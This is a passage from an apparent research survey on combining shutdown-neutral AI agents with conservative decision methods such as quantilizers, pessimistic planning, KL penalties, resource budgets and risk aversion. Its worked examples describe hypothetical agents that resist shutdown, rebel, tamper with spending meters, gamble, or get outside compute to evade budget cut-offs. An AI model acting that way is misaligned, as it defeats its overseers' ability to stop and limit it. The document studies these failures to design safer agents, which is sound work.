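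Suppose, in a variation on Thornley's case, that resisting costs 10 cents. Once the agent has heard the good news, resisting would leave it 10 cents worse off whether the run is long or short, so it allows shutdown. But a policy of resisting after good news puts more of the $5 outcomes among the long runs. This raises the average for long runs from $2.50 to $3.29 and lowers the average for short runs only from $2 to $1.90. The two averages then sum to $5.19 instead of $4.50, so Neutrality+ ranks this policy higher. Quantilizing over whole policies thus gives the agent the kind of advance commitment that Thornley hopes will be rare and costly.

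### A quantilizer sometimes resists shutdown

A quantilizer samples from the top fraction of its options, so it needs a complete ranking of them. Neutrality+ provides one for all the options a competent agent faces in deployment, so we can suppose the quantilizer uses it.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 plans, all equally likely under the base distribution. Only the second-best plan resists shutdown, at a small loss, and the best plan does better than it at every run length. An agent that always takes the best plan never resists. A 0.01-quantilizer picks uniformly at random from the top ten plans, so it resists 10% of the time, up from 0.1% under the base distribution. An agent that instead draws 100 plans from the base distribution and takes the best resists about 8.6% of the time.

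The quantilizer violates Maximality, so Thornley's proof doesn't apply to it. It has to violate Maximality because its bound on harm comes from usually passing over the best option.

The agent still has some protection, because if a share r of the base distribution resists shutdown, a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q resists with a probability of at most r/q. To keep this bound below one in a million when q is 0.01, r must be below one in 100 million. Human-like behaviour probably doesn't meet that standard, since people often argue, stall or look for a way around when somebody tries to stop their work. Thornley expects any resistance by a neutral agent to be open and use few resources, but a quantilizer may sample a secret method that uses many resources if it's in the top fraction.

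Thornley defines preference by reliable choice, which creates a further problem. Suppose a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 can allow shutdown or resist it, and allowing it is better at every run length. If allowing shutdown has a probability of 0.001 under the base distribution, the quantilizer does so only 10% of the time. By Thornley's definition, it has no preference between the two options, although it ranks allowing shutdown higher.

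Preferences of this kind may not even be transitive. For example, three options X, Y and Z, listed from highest to lowest utility, might have base probabilities in the ratio 1 to 9 to 81. When the agent faces only two options, developers rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. With a q of 0.1, the agent always chooses X over Y and Y over Z, but it chooses X over Z only 12% of the time. Thornley gives this behavioural kind of transitivity as an example of a condition simple enough to train into an agent.

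The same mismatch affects testing. Thornley's evidence for POST is that the agent chooses at random between runs of different lengths. A quantilizer may choose at random even if it ranks long runs far above short ones, so developers would need to examine the ranking as well as the choices.

### Removing options before sampling

Developers could try to restore Maximality by removing inferior options before the agent samples. If they remove every option that Neutrality+ ranks below another, only the best option remains (or several that tie), and the agent is a maximizer again. So the filter has to use the weaker Neutrality, under which an option is removed only if another is at least as good at every run length and better at one or more. Under Maximality, the agent then chooses at random among the remaining options, and the base distribution can set the odds.

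This repair weakens the bound. Let m be the survivors' share of the base distribution. Rescaling gives each survivor probability D(a)/m, and quantilizing raises it to at most D(a)/(mq). Expected harm is therefore at most 1/(mq) times that of the base distribution.

| Share that survives the filter, m | Limit on expected harm at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 200 times |
| 0.01 | 10,000 times |
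| 0.001 | 100,000 times |

The share could easily be small. If 1,000 equally likely plans have random, unrelated values in short and long runs, about 7.5 survive on average. A 0.01-quantilizer then takes the best survivor. More possible run lengths would leave more survivors, but plans that do well in short runs often do well in long ones too, which would leave fewer.

Worse, the filter tends to remove modest plans, because under Neutrality the agent favours taking any useful resource it can get without giving anything up. The filter therefore removes much of the restraint the base distribution was supposed to provide.

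A narrower filter would remove only plans that resist shutdown. In the example with 1,000 plans, m is then 0.999, and the limit on harm barely changes. But developers would need a way to recognize resistance, which depends on what people want, and neutrality was meant to make that unnecessary. Thornley presents neutrality as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to align the agent fully (the first line) or to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown (the second). The filter requires much the same judgment as the second line.

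Even so, an imperfect filter helps more in a quantilizer than in a maximizer. Suppose that plans to resist shutdown have a total probability of 0.1% in the base distribution, and the filter removes 99% of that probability. A 0.01-quantilizer can multiply what remains by at most about 100, so it resists at most about 0.1% of the time. A maximizer might search out exactly the plans that the filter misses. Using the filter with a quantilizer is probably the best way to combine the two ideas, though it only makes resistance unlikely, whereas Thornley's argument rules it out.

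Developers could also build a base distribution that gives very little probability to plans that resist shutdown. For example, they could give each plan a weight that falls steeply as its attainable-utility penalty rises. They would then need to choose the penalty's baseline so that the agent isn't penalized for allowing shutdown.

### Planning for the worst case

Another way to be conservative is to take the best option according to a pessimistic estimate. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealized agent that considers many world-models. Each world-model is a complete hypothesis about which observations and rewards follow from the agent's actions, and the agent updates their probabilities as it learns. At every step:

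1. It keeps the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a fixed fraction β.
2. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts.
3. It chooses the policy for which this lowest figure is highest.

A mentor, who may be a person, can act in the agent's place. The agent hands control to the mentor when its estimate of the mentor's reward exceeds its pessimistic estimate of its own by more than a random margin, or when that pessimistic estimate is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the chance of it handing over control tends to zero.

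Their main safety result concerns unprecedented events. Let E be an event that has never happened, and let w_E be the probability that the agent initially gives to a world that matches the real one until E happens and then gives no reward ever again. With a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β)/w_E

the agent never causes E for the first time. Until E happens, no evidence can count against this gloomy model relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set, and the pessimistic value of causing E is zero. The agent then does something else or hands over to the mentor. For example, if w_E is 0.001, a β of 0.99999 gives a guarantee of 99%.

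The developers don't have to describe E in advance, and this makes the result attractive for limiting resource gathering. The first time that the agent holds a million dollars is an unprecedented event, and so is its first theft. However, the guarantee has several weaknesses:

- The agent needs a separate, higher β for any event to which it initially gives a very small w_E.
- Precedent removes the protection. One profitable theft by the mentor refutes the model in which theft ends all reward.
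- The agent may do familiar things more often. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads pays 1 and tails pays 1/2. At every β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. If heads stood for buying spare compute, the agent would buy more of it than the mentor does.
- The method is tractable only for very simple sets of world-models.

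Pessimism doesn't make an agent neutral. When a pessimistic agent is certain about the world, it maximizes expected reward, and in Thornley's Allow/Resist case it resists shutdown. A developer would have to combine pessimism with neutrality. The definition of neutrality allows this because it refers only to what the agent prefers at each run length, and those preferences can be based on worst cases.

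Combining neutrality with conservative choice works only if the agent finds the worst case separately for each run length. In the invented example below, the agent can't rule out either of two models.

| | Short run | Long run | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow, if model A is right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Allow, if model B is right | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Resist, if model A is right | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Resist, if model B is right | 8 | 0 | 8 |

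At each run length, the worst case is 1 for allowing shutdown and 0 for resisting, so a neutral agent with worst-case preferences allows it. An agent that first adds up the values across run lengths and then takes the worst case gets 2 for allowing and 8 for resisting, so it resists and violates Neutrality by its own standards. Averaging the two models would also favour allowing at each length, by 5 to 4, so the agent resists only because it takes the worst case after adding instead of before.

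Thornley's derivation of Neutrality+ doesn't apply to the pessimist. It assumes that, within each run length, the agent's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, including Independence. Under Independence, a mixture of two equally good options can't be better than either. Suppose that X pays $10 if model A is right and nothing if model B is right, and that Y does the reverse. Each pays nothing in its worst case, so the pessimist is indifferent between them. But a coin toss between X and Y has an expected value of $5 under both models, so the pessimist prefers the toss. This preference also violates the weaker version of Independence that Thornley uses to compare lotteries over several run lengths.

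A developer could replace Neutrality+ with a rule that adds up the worst cases for each length. This rule satisfies Neutrality, but it doesn't follow from Thornley's conditions, so the developer would have to train it directly. It would also change the agent's choice in Exploit or Invest, where exploiting scored 2 and investing scored 3 under Neutrality+. If the investment has a 10% chance of failing, investing still scores 2.7 under Neutrality+. Under the new rule, if the agent's set includes a model in which the investment fails, the worst case for investing is 0, and the agent exploits. This pessimistic agent will gather less through investment, but it loses some of the usefulness that motivated Neutrality+.

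Pessimism discourages new ways of resisting shutdown because they have no precedent, but it may also discourage new ways of complying. If the agent has to run a special routine when it receives the shutdown signal, and has never seen anyone run it, the pessimistic model predicts zero reward for trying. A mentor should therefore demonstrate the routine before deployment.

A more recent paper, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), puts the caution into the agent's beliefs instead of its choice rule. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes it could also receive a large negative reward, −L. After consistently high rewards, it becomes averse to new schemes that might lead to −L. For example, suppose the agent reliably earns 0.9 and could try a new scheme that would earn 1 if it succeeds. If L is 999, the agent declines the scheme when it thinks the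 chance of receiving −L is above one in 10,000.

That calculation is an ordinary expectation, so the approach should be compatible with both Maximality and Neutrality+ if a developer applies it within each run length. The same is true of agents for which each extra dollar matters less than the last. This kind of risk aversion, unlike quantilizing, is compatible with maximizing expected utility, as noted in the reply at Forethought. These two seem to fit neutrality best of the conservative methods here. The weakness of Ebtekar and Cohen's approach is that it relies on the agent continuing to believe something false, as do attempts to convince agents that shutdown is impossible.

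### Penalties for departing from a trusted policy

Developers of language models already use a conservative method. They subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to how far the agent's behaviour departs from that of a base policy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = the sum over a of π(a) · ln(π(a)/D(a))

Here π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and D(a) is the probability that the base policy takes it. An agent that is certain to take action a has a KL divergence from the base policy of ln(1/D(a)), which is about 13.8 if the base policy takes that action one time in a million.

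Unlike a quantilizer, this method has no fixed limit on how much it can multiply an action's probability. The best policy weights each action by D(a) · exp(U(a)/λ), where D is the base policy, U is the utility and λ is the weight of the penalty. An action with enough utility can therefore become the most likely choice, however rare it is in the base policy. For a one-in-a-million theft, this happens roughly when its utility exceeds that of the usual plan by more than 13.8λ.

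*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) also shows that the penalty can fail to prevent bad behaviour when the base policy is a Bayesian predictor of the trusted policy. When the paper was written, the leading language models all used a base policy that predicted what text would come next. As a rough example, suppose the trusted person would never steal, but the predictor assigns a 99% chance to the person never stealing and a 1% chance to the person stealing half the time in this situation. The predictor then gives theft a probability of 0.5%, so the penalty for certain theft is only 5.3λ, whereas it would be infinite if measured against the person's real policy.

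Cohen and colleagues' theoretical proposal replaces "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Under the second principle, doubt about whether a trusted person would do something counts against the agent doing it. In their example, the agent would not steal, because the person probably never would.

Neither version guarantees that an agent allows shutdown. With a KL penalty, the best policy gives some probability to every action the base policy might take, so it conflicts with Maximality in the same way as a quantilizer. The penalty can also make a neutral agent more likely to resist shutdown. Thornley's paperclip agent makes one more paperclip at each run length if it allows shutdown. But if the base policy resists 90% of the time and λ is 1, the best policy at either run length still resists 77% of the time. A base policy that reliably accepts shutdown would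 have the opposite effect, so developers who use this method should check how the base policy responds to shutdown.

### Power-seeking without maximizing

The fifth chapter of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* extends the theorems about optimal policies to a wide range of decision procedures, including ones that don't maximize. The results, which Turner proved with Prasad Tadepalli, apply to procedures that are retargetable, meaning that a change in some parameter, such as the agent's goal, can redirect them from one set of outcomes to another. Under suitable conditions, most parameter settings of such a procedure lead to power-seeking, and the proportion grows with the amount of power at stake. Turner adds that useful methods of training AI are often retargetable.

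Averaged over goals, a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution avoids shutdown as often as a maximizer does, so it isn't enough to stop maximizing. In the earlier case, where shutdown has 99 alternatives, a maximizer chooses shutdown in 1% of the possible orders. A 0.1-quantilizer has shutdown among its top ten states in 10% of the orders and then chooses it a tenth of the time, so it also chooses shutdown 1% of the time overall.

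The result is different if the base distribution favours shutdown. If shutdown has a base probability of 0.9 and the other 99 states share the remaining 0.1, an agent with a q of 0.2 ends up in one of those 99 states at most half the time, whatever its goal. This arithmetic, which isn't in Turner's thesis, suggests that the restraint comes from the base distribution, and that a quantilizer preserves it only to the extent that q is large.

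Thorstad's doubts about predicting behaviour by counting goals also apply to the extended theorems. The limit of D(a)/q doesn't depend on such counting because it holds for each goal separately, but it applies equally to useful actions. A larger q makes an agent harder to redirect towards gathering resources, and also less likely to find an unusual solution to the task its developers set.

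## Can a resource budget, a bounded goal or a short horizon set the cap?

A resource budget can cap what a neutral agent gathers if exceeding it carries a penalty at every run length. Bounding the agent's goal doesn't set a cap, because extra resources nearly always make success slightly more likely. A short horizon rules out only gathering that would take too long to help the agent. All three are easier to build than an attainable-utility penalty or a quantilizer, since nobody has to estimate what the agent could achieve or supply a trusted distribution of actions.

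### Three ways to enforce a budget

Suppose a company allows an agent to spend $100 on cloud computing. It could enforce the limit with:

- a hard block, where the payment system declines any purchase that would take the total above $100
- a charge, where the agent's utility falls by some amount for every dollar above $100
- shutdown, where a monitor sends the shutdown signal once the total passes $100.

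A hard block works on any agent, neutral or not, because it doesn't depend on the agent's preferences. But it limits only what the meter counts. The agent might sign up for free trials, use another team's servers or persuade a customer to run its code, and the meter would still show $100. The company also has to decide whether to limit holdings or spending. If an account can never hold more than $100 but refills every hour, the agent can spend $2,400 a day.

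A block also does not weaken the agent's motive. If extra compute is worth $20 to the agent at every run length, and signing up for free trials costs it $5, Neutrality implies that it signs up.

Penalizing an action changes an agent's motive for taking it. For example, Thornley's retraining against theft subtracts 2 from the utility of stealing, though subtracting anything more than 1 would make honest work the better option. A penalty for overspending works the same way, regardless of how overspending affects the chance of shutdown.

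The charge has to come promptly, though. Suppose overspending on the first day is worth 1 to the agent, the charge comes on day 30, and shutdown may come at the end of any day up to then. Overspending leaves the agent better off in the 29 shorter runs and worse off only in the longest. Neutrality doesn't settle whether the agent overspends, and an agent with Neutrality+ that weights all 30 lengths equally will overspend unless the charge exceeds 30. If the charge comes at purchase, it only has to exceed 1.

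Shutdown stops a neutral agent but does not deter it, because the agent will not give up anything to avoid an early shutdown. The real limit is therefore $100 plus whatever the agent can spend before the monitor acts. If the monitor checks once an hour and the agent can spend $500 an hour, the limit is about $600. An ordinary agent might stop at $100 to keep running.

One advantage of shutdown is that a neutral agent gains nothing at any run length by tampering with a meter that only triggers shutdown, and tampering takes effort. If the meter controls a block instead, a false reading gives the agent more compute in a run of the same length, so it has a reason to tamper.

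| Enforcement | Does it deter a neutral agent from overspending? | Does the agent have a reason to tamper with the meter? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block | No, but it prevents any overspending that the meter counts | Yes |
| Charge based on the meter's reading | Yes | Yes |
| Charge based on actual spending | Yes | No |
| Shutdown | No, but it stops the agent afterwards | No |

Penalizing an agent for the resources it actually uses looks best on both counts, but developers have to train the agent to care about its actual use. They would measure its resource use with a meter during training, so they might end up with an agent that cares about the meter reading instead. It would be sensible to keep shutdown as a backup and trigger it from a separate meter.

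### Why shutdown at the limit can encourage gambling

Shutting an agent down for overspending has a less obvious fault when luck decides whether the agent crosses the limit. Suppose an agent manages $10 for a user, and a monitor shuts it down after the first step if the balance reaches zero. The agent can keep the money, with a 1% chance of early shutdown for some other reason, or bet everything on a 1% chance of ending up with $25. If it wins the bet, it always avoids early shutdown. The balance doesn't change in any other way.

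| Option | Balance after a short run | Balance after a long run | Sum | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | $10 | $10 | 20 | $10 |
| Bet it | $0 | $25 | 25 | $0.25 |

An agent that maximizes the expected balance keeps the money, but an agent with Neutrality+ and equal weights takes the bet. The second agent loses in every short run and wins in every long one, so by ignoring how likely each length is, it ignores how likely it is to win. It would take any bet with a prize above $20, even at odds of a million to one.

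This case is not in Thornley's paper, but it has the same cause as the case where an agent treats successful resistance as a sign of its own power. In both, the agent can infer something about how well its plan went from the length of the run. Neutrality alone doesn't determine whether the agent takes the bet.

The remedy is to make the length of the run independent of the balance. If an agent that has lost everything keeps running with nothing to spend, the bet averages $0.25 at both lengths, and the agent keeps the money. Blocking spending when the balance reaches zero is therefore safer than shutting the agent down at that point.

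### Cutting off supplies

Developers might also enforce a budget by cutting off an overspending agent's power, compute or network access. If they do this without sending the shutdown signal, a neutral agent will treat the cut-off as an accident and may use resources to avoid it.

The rubbish-collecting robot in Thornley's Cross or Wait case does the same with traffic. It earns 3 by waiting for a gap. If it crosses at once, it earns 4 if it gets across and nothing if a car hits it, which averages 2. It would wait whenever the chance of being hit was above 25%. Thornley adds that all runs in which the shutdown signal never arrives count as the same length, so a neutral agent can also guard against accidents in those runs.

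This is good behaviour here, but suppose the danger is a billing system instead of a car. The agent's compute allowance lasts for one step. It can work then, or it can spend that step getting an account with an outside supplier and work for the remaining three steps. The table compares two policies, using invented figures.

| What the developers do | Total if the agent works within its allowance | Total if it gets an outside supply |
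|---|---|---|
| Cut off compute after step one, and send the signal at step five | 1 | 3 |
| Send the signal with the cut-off: short run | 1 | 0 |
| Send the signal with the cut-off: long run | 4 | 3 |

Under the policy in the first row, Neutrality requires the agent to get an outside supply, so the budget causes the behaviour it was meant to prevent. If the signal always accompanies the cut-off, the developers never cut off the compute in a long run, so an agent that stays within its allowance can work for all four steps. Staying within the allowance is then better at both run lengths.

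Sending the signal turns the cut-off into an ordinary shutdown, so the prospect of a cut-off no longer deters the agent and may encourage it to gamble. Developers would do best to send the signal whenever they cut off supplies in an emergency, and to use charges for routine limits.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies a similar pressure in agents that may have to stop when their resources run out. It shows with theory and numerical examples that "survival pressure" changes how these agents treat risk, and warns that this can put an agent at odds with the people it works for. Neutrality removes the part of this pressure that comes from a signalled shutdown, but an agent that can run out of compute while its run officially continues still faces the rest.

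### Bounded goals

A bounded goal has a maximum utility. For example, finishing a task might be worth 1 and failing 0. Even an agent whose only goal is to book a flight could have a use for a data centre, because it can never be quite certain of success and more resources usually make success a little more likely. The invented figures below illustrate this.

| Units the agent holds | Chance of success | Value after a charge of 0.0001 per unit |
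|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.949 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.980 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.899 |

If units are free, the agent takes 1,000, and it would take 10,000 if that raised the chance of success to 0.9999. This holds for any run long enough for the agent to do the task. The agent may also keep gathering after it finishes the task, because it could use more compute to check that it has finished.

A bounded goal does limit what an agent will risk. Going from 100 units to 1,000 raises its chance of success by only 0.9 percentage points, so it won't gather the extra units if doing so adds one percentage point to the chance of failure. An ordinary agent counts being switched off before finishing as a failure. A neutral agent ignores the extra chance of an early shutdown, so a bounded goal restrains it less.

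The charge of 0.0001 per unit makes the agent stop at 100 units, as would any charge in the fairly wide range from 0.00001 to about 0.00044. A charge below that range lets the agent go to 1,000 units, and one above it keeps the agent at 10. Developers can interpret the charge directly as the chance of success they would give up to save one unit.

The agent could instead aim for a chance of success of at least 0.95 and then use as few units as possible. It would stop at 10 units without any charge. However, this rule violates Independence, one of the standard axioms behind Thornley's derivation of Neutrality+. The agent is indifferent between chances of 0.95 and 0.999 if both use the same number of units. But if a coin toss decides whether either plan goes ahead, the chances fall to 0.475 and 0.4995. Both are below the target, so the agent now prefers the higher one. Developers would also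 have to train this rule directly, whereas a charge per unit fits into the utilities that Neutrality+ already uses.

### Making the agent plan for short runs

In Exploit or Invest, where the agent can take $1 at once or $3 a step later, Neutrality+ favours investing if short and long runs have equal weight. Developers can change those weights. If w is the weight on the short run and 1 − w the weight on the long run, the options score:

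- Exploit: w · 1 + (1 − w) · 1 = 1
- Invest: w · 0 + (1 − w) · 3 = 3(1 − w)

The agent invests only if w is below 2/3.

Thornley explains how training could set the weights. If the agent is indifferent between a gamble that pays an extra $1 in a short run and one that pays it in a long run, the weights are equal and w is 1/2. Developers would instil this indifference by training the agent to choose at random between the two gambles, but to choose reliably when either payment changes. To set w to 3/4, they would train the agent to be indifferent between an extra $1 in a short run and an extra $3 in a long one. Investing would then score 0.75, and the agent would exploit.

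The agent can know the real chance of early shutdown, but its choices follow the trained weights. In Thornley's case, the real chance is 1%, so investing earns the user $2.97 on average and exploiting earns $1. An agent with a w of 3/4 exploits, which costs its user $1.97 on average.

If a run could have many possible lengths, developers could weight those lengths so that the agent acts as if it faced a 10% chance of shutdown after every step. A dollar earned at the tenth step would then count as 39 cents, and one earned at the fiftieth as about half a cent. If this agent could spend $100 on a server that would earn $5 at every later step, those earnings would count as only $45, so it wouldn't buy the server. If it acted as if the chance of shutdown were 1% per step, they would count as $495 and it would buy.

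For the same reason, an agent that turns down the server will also turn down useful repairs, experiments and staff training whose benefits take as long to arrive. Developers could accept that loss in an agent that answers customer emails, but not in one that runs a research project.

A short horizon also fails to stop three kinds of gathering:

- It has no effect on gains that come at once. An agent that prefers stealing $2 to earning $1 at every run length will steal whatever the weights are.
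- It encourages borrowing. If the agent can borrow $100 now and repay $150 at step 20, the repayment counts as only about $20, so it takes the loan.
- It allows fast growth. Money that grows by 12% per step is still worth reinvesting, because 1.12 × 0.9 is slightly more than 1. After 50 steps of reinvestment, the agent would have about 289 times its original stake.

A short horizon therefore sets a minimum rate of return but doesn't cap the total resources an agent gathers. It would restrain an agent that can only grow slowly, but an agent with a quick, repeatable source of profit would also need a budget.

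### Risk aversion about resources

Limits of this kind would matter less if agents had little interest in large amounts of resources. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill, accepts that it might be best to create agents that don't care about resources at all, but expects this to be difficult. It cites Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012), who argued that resources help with almost any goal. Many training tasks also require agents to acquire resources, so training is likely to reinforce the habit. The essay therefore suggests making agents value each extra dollar less than the one before.

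It recommends constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), in which the utility of having m dollars is

u(m) = 1 − e^(−αm)

where a larger α means more caution. With an α of 0.01, the agent prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Its utility can't exceed 1, so even the whole universe is worth little more to it than a few hundred dollars. If it thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and a promised payment has a 51% chance of arriving, $394 is enough to keep it loyal. Spread over time, that is about 10 cents a day.

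A smaller incentive is enough to stop these agents from gathering money, but they still gain utility from having more. By the formula, the first dollar adds about 0.01 to utility, and a dollar on top of $1,000 adds about 0.00000045. Because that gain is still positive, the agent takes any money that comes without a penalty. A small penalty can make it stop. The table shows where an agent with an α of 0.01 stops if each dollar it holds lowers its utility by a fixed amount.

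| Charge per dollar | The agent stops at |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | $230 |
| 0.0001 | $461 |
| 0.00001 | $691 |

These figures come from applying Forethought's formula to a charge that the essay doesn't discuss. A tenfold error in the charge moves the cap by only $230. But for an agent that values every dollar equally, a charge slightly too low sets no cap. Of the methods in this section, risk aversion combined with a small charge is probably the least sensitive to mistakes, though developers have to match the charge to α. At an α of 0.000001, which the essay also considers, the first dollar adds only about 0.000001 to utility, so the agent would want no money with any of the charges in the table.

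The charge can't simply be the effort of acquiring more money. People often work less hard for money once they are rich, which naturally limits how much they gather. Forethought proposes training agents to work equally hard at any level of wealth so that they remain useful, but this would remove that limit.

Too much caution causes a different problem. Suppose the agent can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. It cooperates if its risk aversion (α) is 0.01, but steals if α is above about 0.07. Very cautious agents might commit many small, safe thefts, which a budget that covers only large purchases could miss.

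### Combining risk aversion with neutrality

Some of the safety of risk-averse agents comes from the threat of shutdown. Forethought expects that people will shut down agents that use their money suspiciously and that risk-averse agents will be wary of this, but an agent that is neutral about shutdown won't be. Forethought's other reason for expecting slow growth is that risk-averse agents will avoid risky investments. This still applies to a neutral agent as long as a bad investment doesn't end its run.

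The possibility of shutdown can also stop the payments from securing cooperation. Suppose an agent thinks that a promised $394 has a 40% chance of arriving and that a rebellion has a 1% chance of success. The payment is worth 0.39 and the rebellion 0.01, so an ordinary risk-averse agent cooperates. Now suppose the agent has Neutrality+ with equal weights, a failed rebellion always leads to early shutdown, and a successful one always leads to a long run. Cooperating scores 0.39 at each length, for a sum of 0.78. Rebelling scores 0 in a short run and 1 in a long one, for a sum of 1. The agent therefore rebels because, as in the gambling case, it ignores its chance of success.

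Thornley's reply about evidence of power helps here, because an agent like this prefers the attempt that uses the fewest resources, which will usually fail. But an agent that keeps making such attempts is still a problem. It would be better if the agent lost its payment after a failed rebellion but the failure didn't determine when its run ends. Rebelling would then score 0.01 at each run length, and the agent would cooperate. Neither the essay nor Thornley's paper on POST works through this combination.

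Whether a cap works may also depend on whose money it covers. Forethought's proposal covers resources under the agent's own control. Forethought also suggests paying agents in ways that make them less cautious with a user's money, much as hedge funds structure traders' bonuses. In most of Thornley's examples, the agent cares about the user's bank balance. An agent might have little interest in a second $1,000 for itself and still steal for its user, especially if its pay depended on the user's profits.

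### Can developers train risk aversion?

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to give this kind of risk aversion to two Qwen and two Gemma open models. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the CARA formula with an α of 0.01. They then trained each model to respond, without seeing the description, as a copy that had read it would. The training used 960 open-ended situations, such as managing personal finances or allocating compute. It included no menus of options with stated probabilities, which the tests used along with several other formats.

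The results depended on the model. When the researchers changed the format of the test, for example by replacing numbers with words like "likely", the best character-trained Qwen models averaged 90% and 95% on four measures of risk aversion. Qwen models trained directly on the original format averaged between 46% and 57%. On the Gemma models, direct training worked as well as character training, or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down favourable gambles in every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

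In the Gemma models, where the effect was clearest, risk aversion about money carried over strongly to GPU hours but more weakly to another user's money. This fits the worry about agents that gather resources on a user's behalf. All four models also became more likely to choose immediate rewards. If this reflects a shorter horizon, these agents might be less likely to make slow investments and more likely to borrow, so developers would need to test for both.

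The largest uncertainty is whether risk aversion holds at high stakes. Forethought reports that in experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2026), models applied what they learned from small gambles to astronomically large ones substantially, but imperfectly, though the choices were hypothetical. Developers can't safely train an agent on real opportunities to seize enormous resources, so they would have to rely on the same kind of generalization where a cap matters most.

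## What have the proposals and experiments closest to the combination shown?

None of the closest work has tested the combination. The nearest proposed design comes from the computer scientist Aran Nayebi, whose agent defers to people about shutdown and has an impact penalty. But that agent isn't shutdown-neutral, and Nayebi reports no experiments. Other researchers have trained gridworld agents and language models towards shutdown-neutrality, but they didn't use an impact penalty or measure what the agents gathered.

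### Nayebi's five terms

Nayebi's agent plays a game with a person. It makes a private observation, sends the person a message, and then chooses one of three moves. It can act at once and disable its off-switch, wait for the person's approval, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it act or turns it off. Five terms determine its utility:

1. **Deference** is +1 if the agent waits, and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
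2. **Switch access** is 0 if the agent's move leaves the expected chance that the off-switch works unchanged, and as low as −1 if it doesn't.
3. **Truthfulness** is +1 if everything in the message is true and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact** runs from 0 down to −1. It is minus the average change in a set of auxiliary measures of the world.
5. **Task reward** lies between −B and B.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these terms, with weights α1 to α5 in descending order. For the safety terms to dominate, the weights must also meet three conditions:

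- α1 > α3 + α4/2 + B·α5
- α3 > α4/2 + B·α5
- α4 > 2B·α5/|c_min|

Nayebi defines c_min as the "smallest negative value" of the low-impact term, which could mean the negative value closest to zero or the one furthest from it. The proof has to show that even the slightest impact outweighs any gain in task reward, so c_min must be the one closest to zero.

For example, with B = 1, a smallest impact of 0.5, and weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, the conditions become 10 > 9.5, 6 > 3.5 and 5 > 4, which all hold. They would fail if an impact of 0.1 were possible, because the penalty for that impact would be only 0.5, while the difference between the worst and best task results is worth 2. The low-impact weight would then have to exceed 20, and the three weights above it would have to rise too.

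### What the theorems guarantee

Nayebi proves that, under these conditions, the best policy in a one-round game always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and minimizes its impact. It pursues the task only after meeting these requirements. This doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since a person who approves everything will also approve harmful actions. Nayebi proves that the person benefits on average if they refuse whenever refusing is better and if immediate shutdown does no harm on average.

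A second theorem allows for errors in what the agent has learned. It limits the chance of failure, meaning that the agent lies, has an avoidable impact or doesn't wait:

chance of failure ≤ (1/Δ1 + 1/Δ2 + 1/Δ3) · (planning error + 4 · utility error)

The three Δs are safety margins that depend on the weights. In the example above they are 1, 5 and 0.5, so the first bracket equals 3.2. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, the learned utility can then be wrong by at most about 0.0008, even with perfect planning. Because the utility ranges from −30 to 17, this limit is very hard for a system that learns from data to meet.

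The multi-round theorem covers agents that create other agents, as long as the created agents inherit the same five terms. It requires every margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights (with α5 multiplied by B), where γ is the discount rate. With the example weights, γ must be below about 0.008, so a reward one round later counts for less than 1% of an immediate one.

Better weights don't help much. Nayebi's appendix implies that suitable weights exist for γ up to 0.2 when the smallest impact is 0.5. But Nayebi raises the low-impact weight without accounting for how far the three larger weights must rise with it. When those increases are included, no weights satisfy the theorem's conditions at a γ of 0.05 or more. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but doesn't show how to do so without also reducing the margins.

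Patience is a problem for this design as well as for the proof. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the person is about to turn the agent off but would let it continue if it got through this round. With the example weights, the agent loses at most 35 by acting without approval. If it survives, it can wait for approval in twenty more rounds and earn 10 each time, which is worth about 79 after discounting. If shutdown would end these rewards for deference, the agent acts without approval to avoid being shut down.

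A neutral agent with the same five terms would wait, because acting without approval leaves it worse off at every run length. This calculation is not in Nayebi's paper, but it suggests the two approaches could complement each other. Neutrality would remove the motive to collect deference rewards for longer. Nayebi's terms would penalize resistance even when disabling the switch takes no effort, the case where Thornley's argument for neutrality is weakest.

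The two approaches also differ in how they treat self-shutdown. Nayebi's agent scores 20 lower if it switches itself off than if it waits, however the task is going. A neutral agent won't give anything up to be switched off, but it has no preference against a shorter run.

The other multi-round guarantees are weak at realistic lengths:

- The allowed error shrinks rapidly with each round. With the example weights and a γ of 0.005, the combined error must be under four millionths before the limit on failure over three rounds even falls below 100%.
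- Nayebi represents the loss of human control on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 100 rounds without a failure, the theorem limits the chance of passing 0.9 to 99.6%, which rules out almost nothing.
- The guarantee that people benefit requires the worst expected task result in a safe round to be at least as good as the best possible result.

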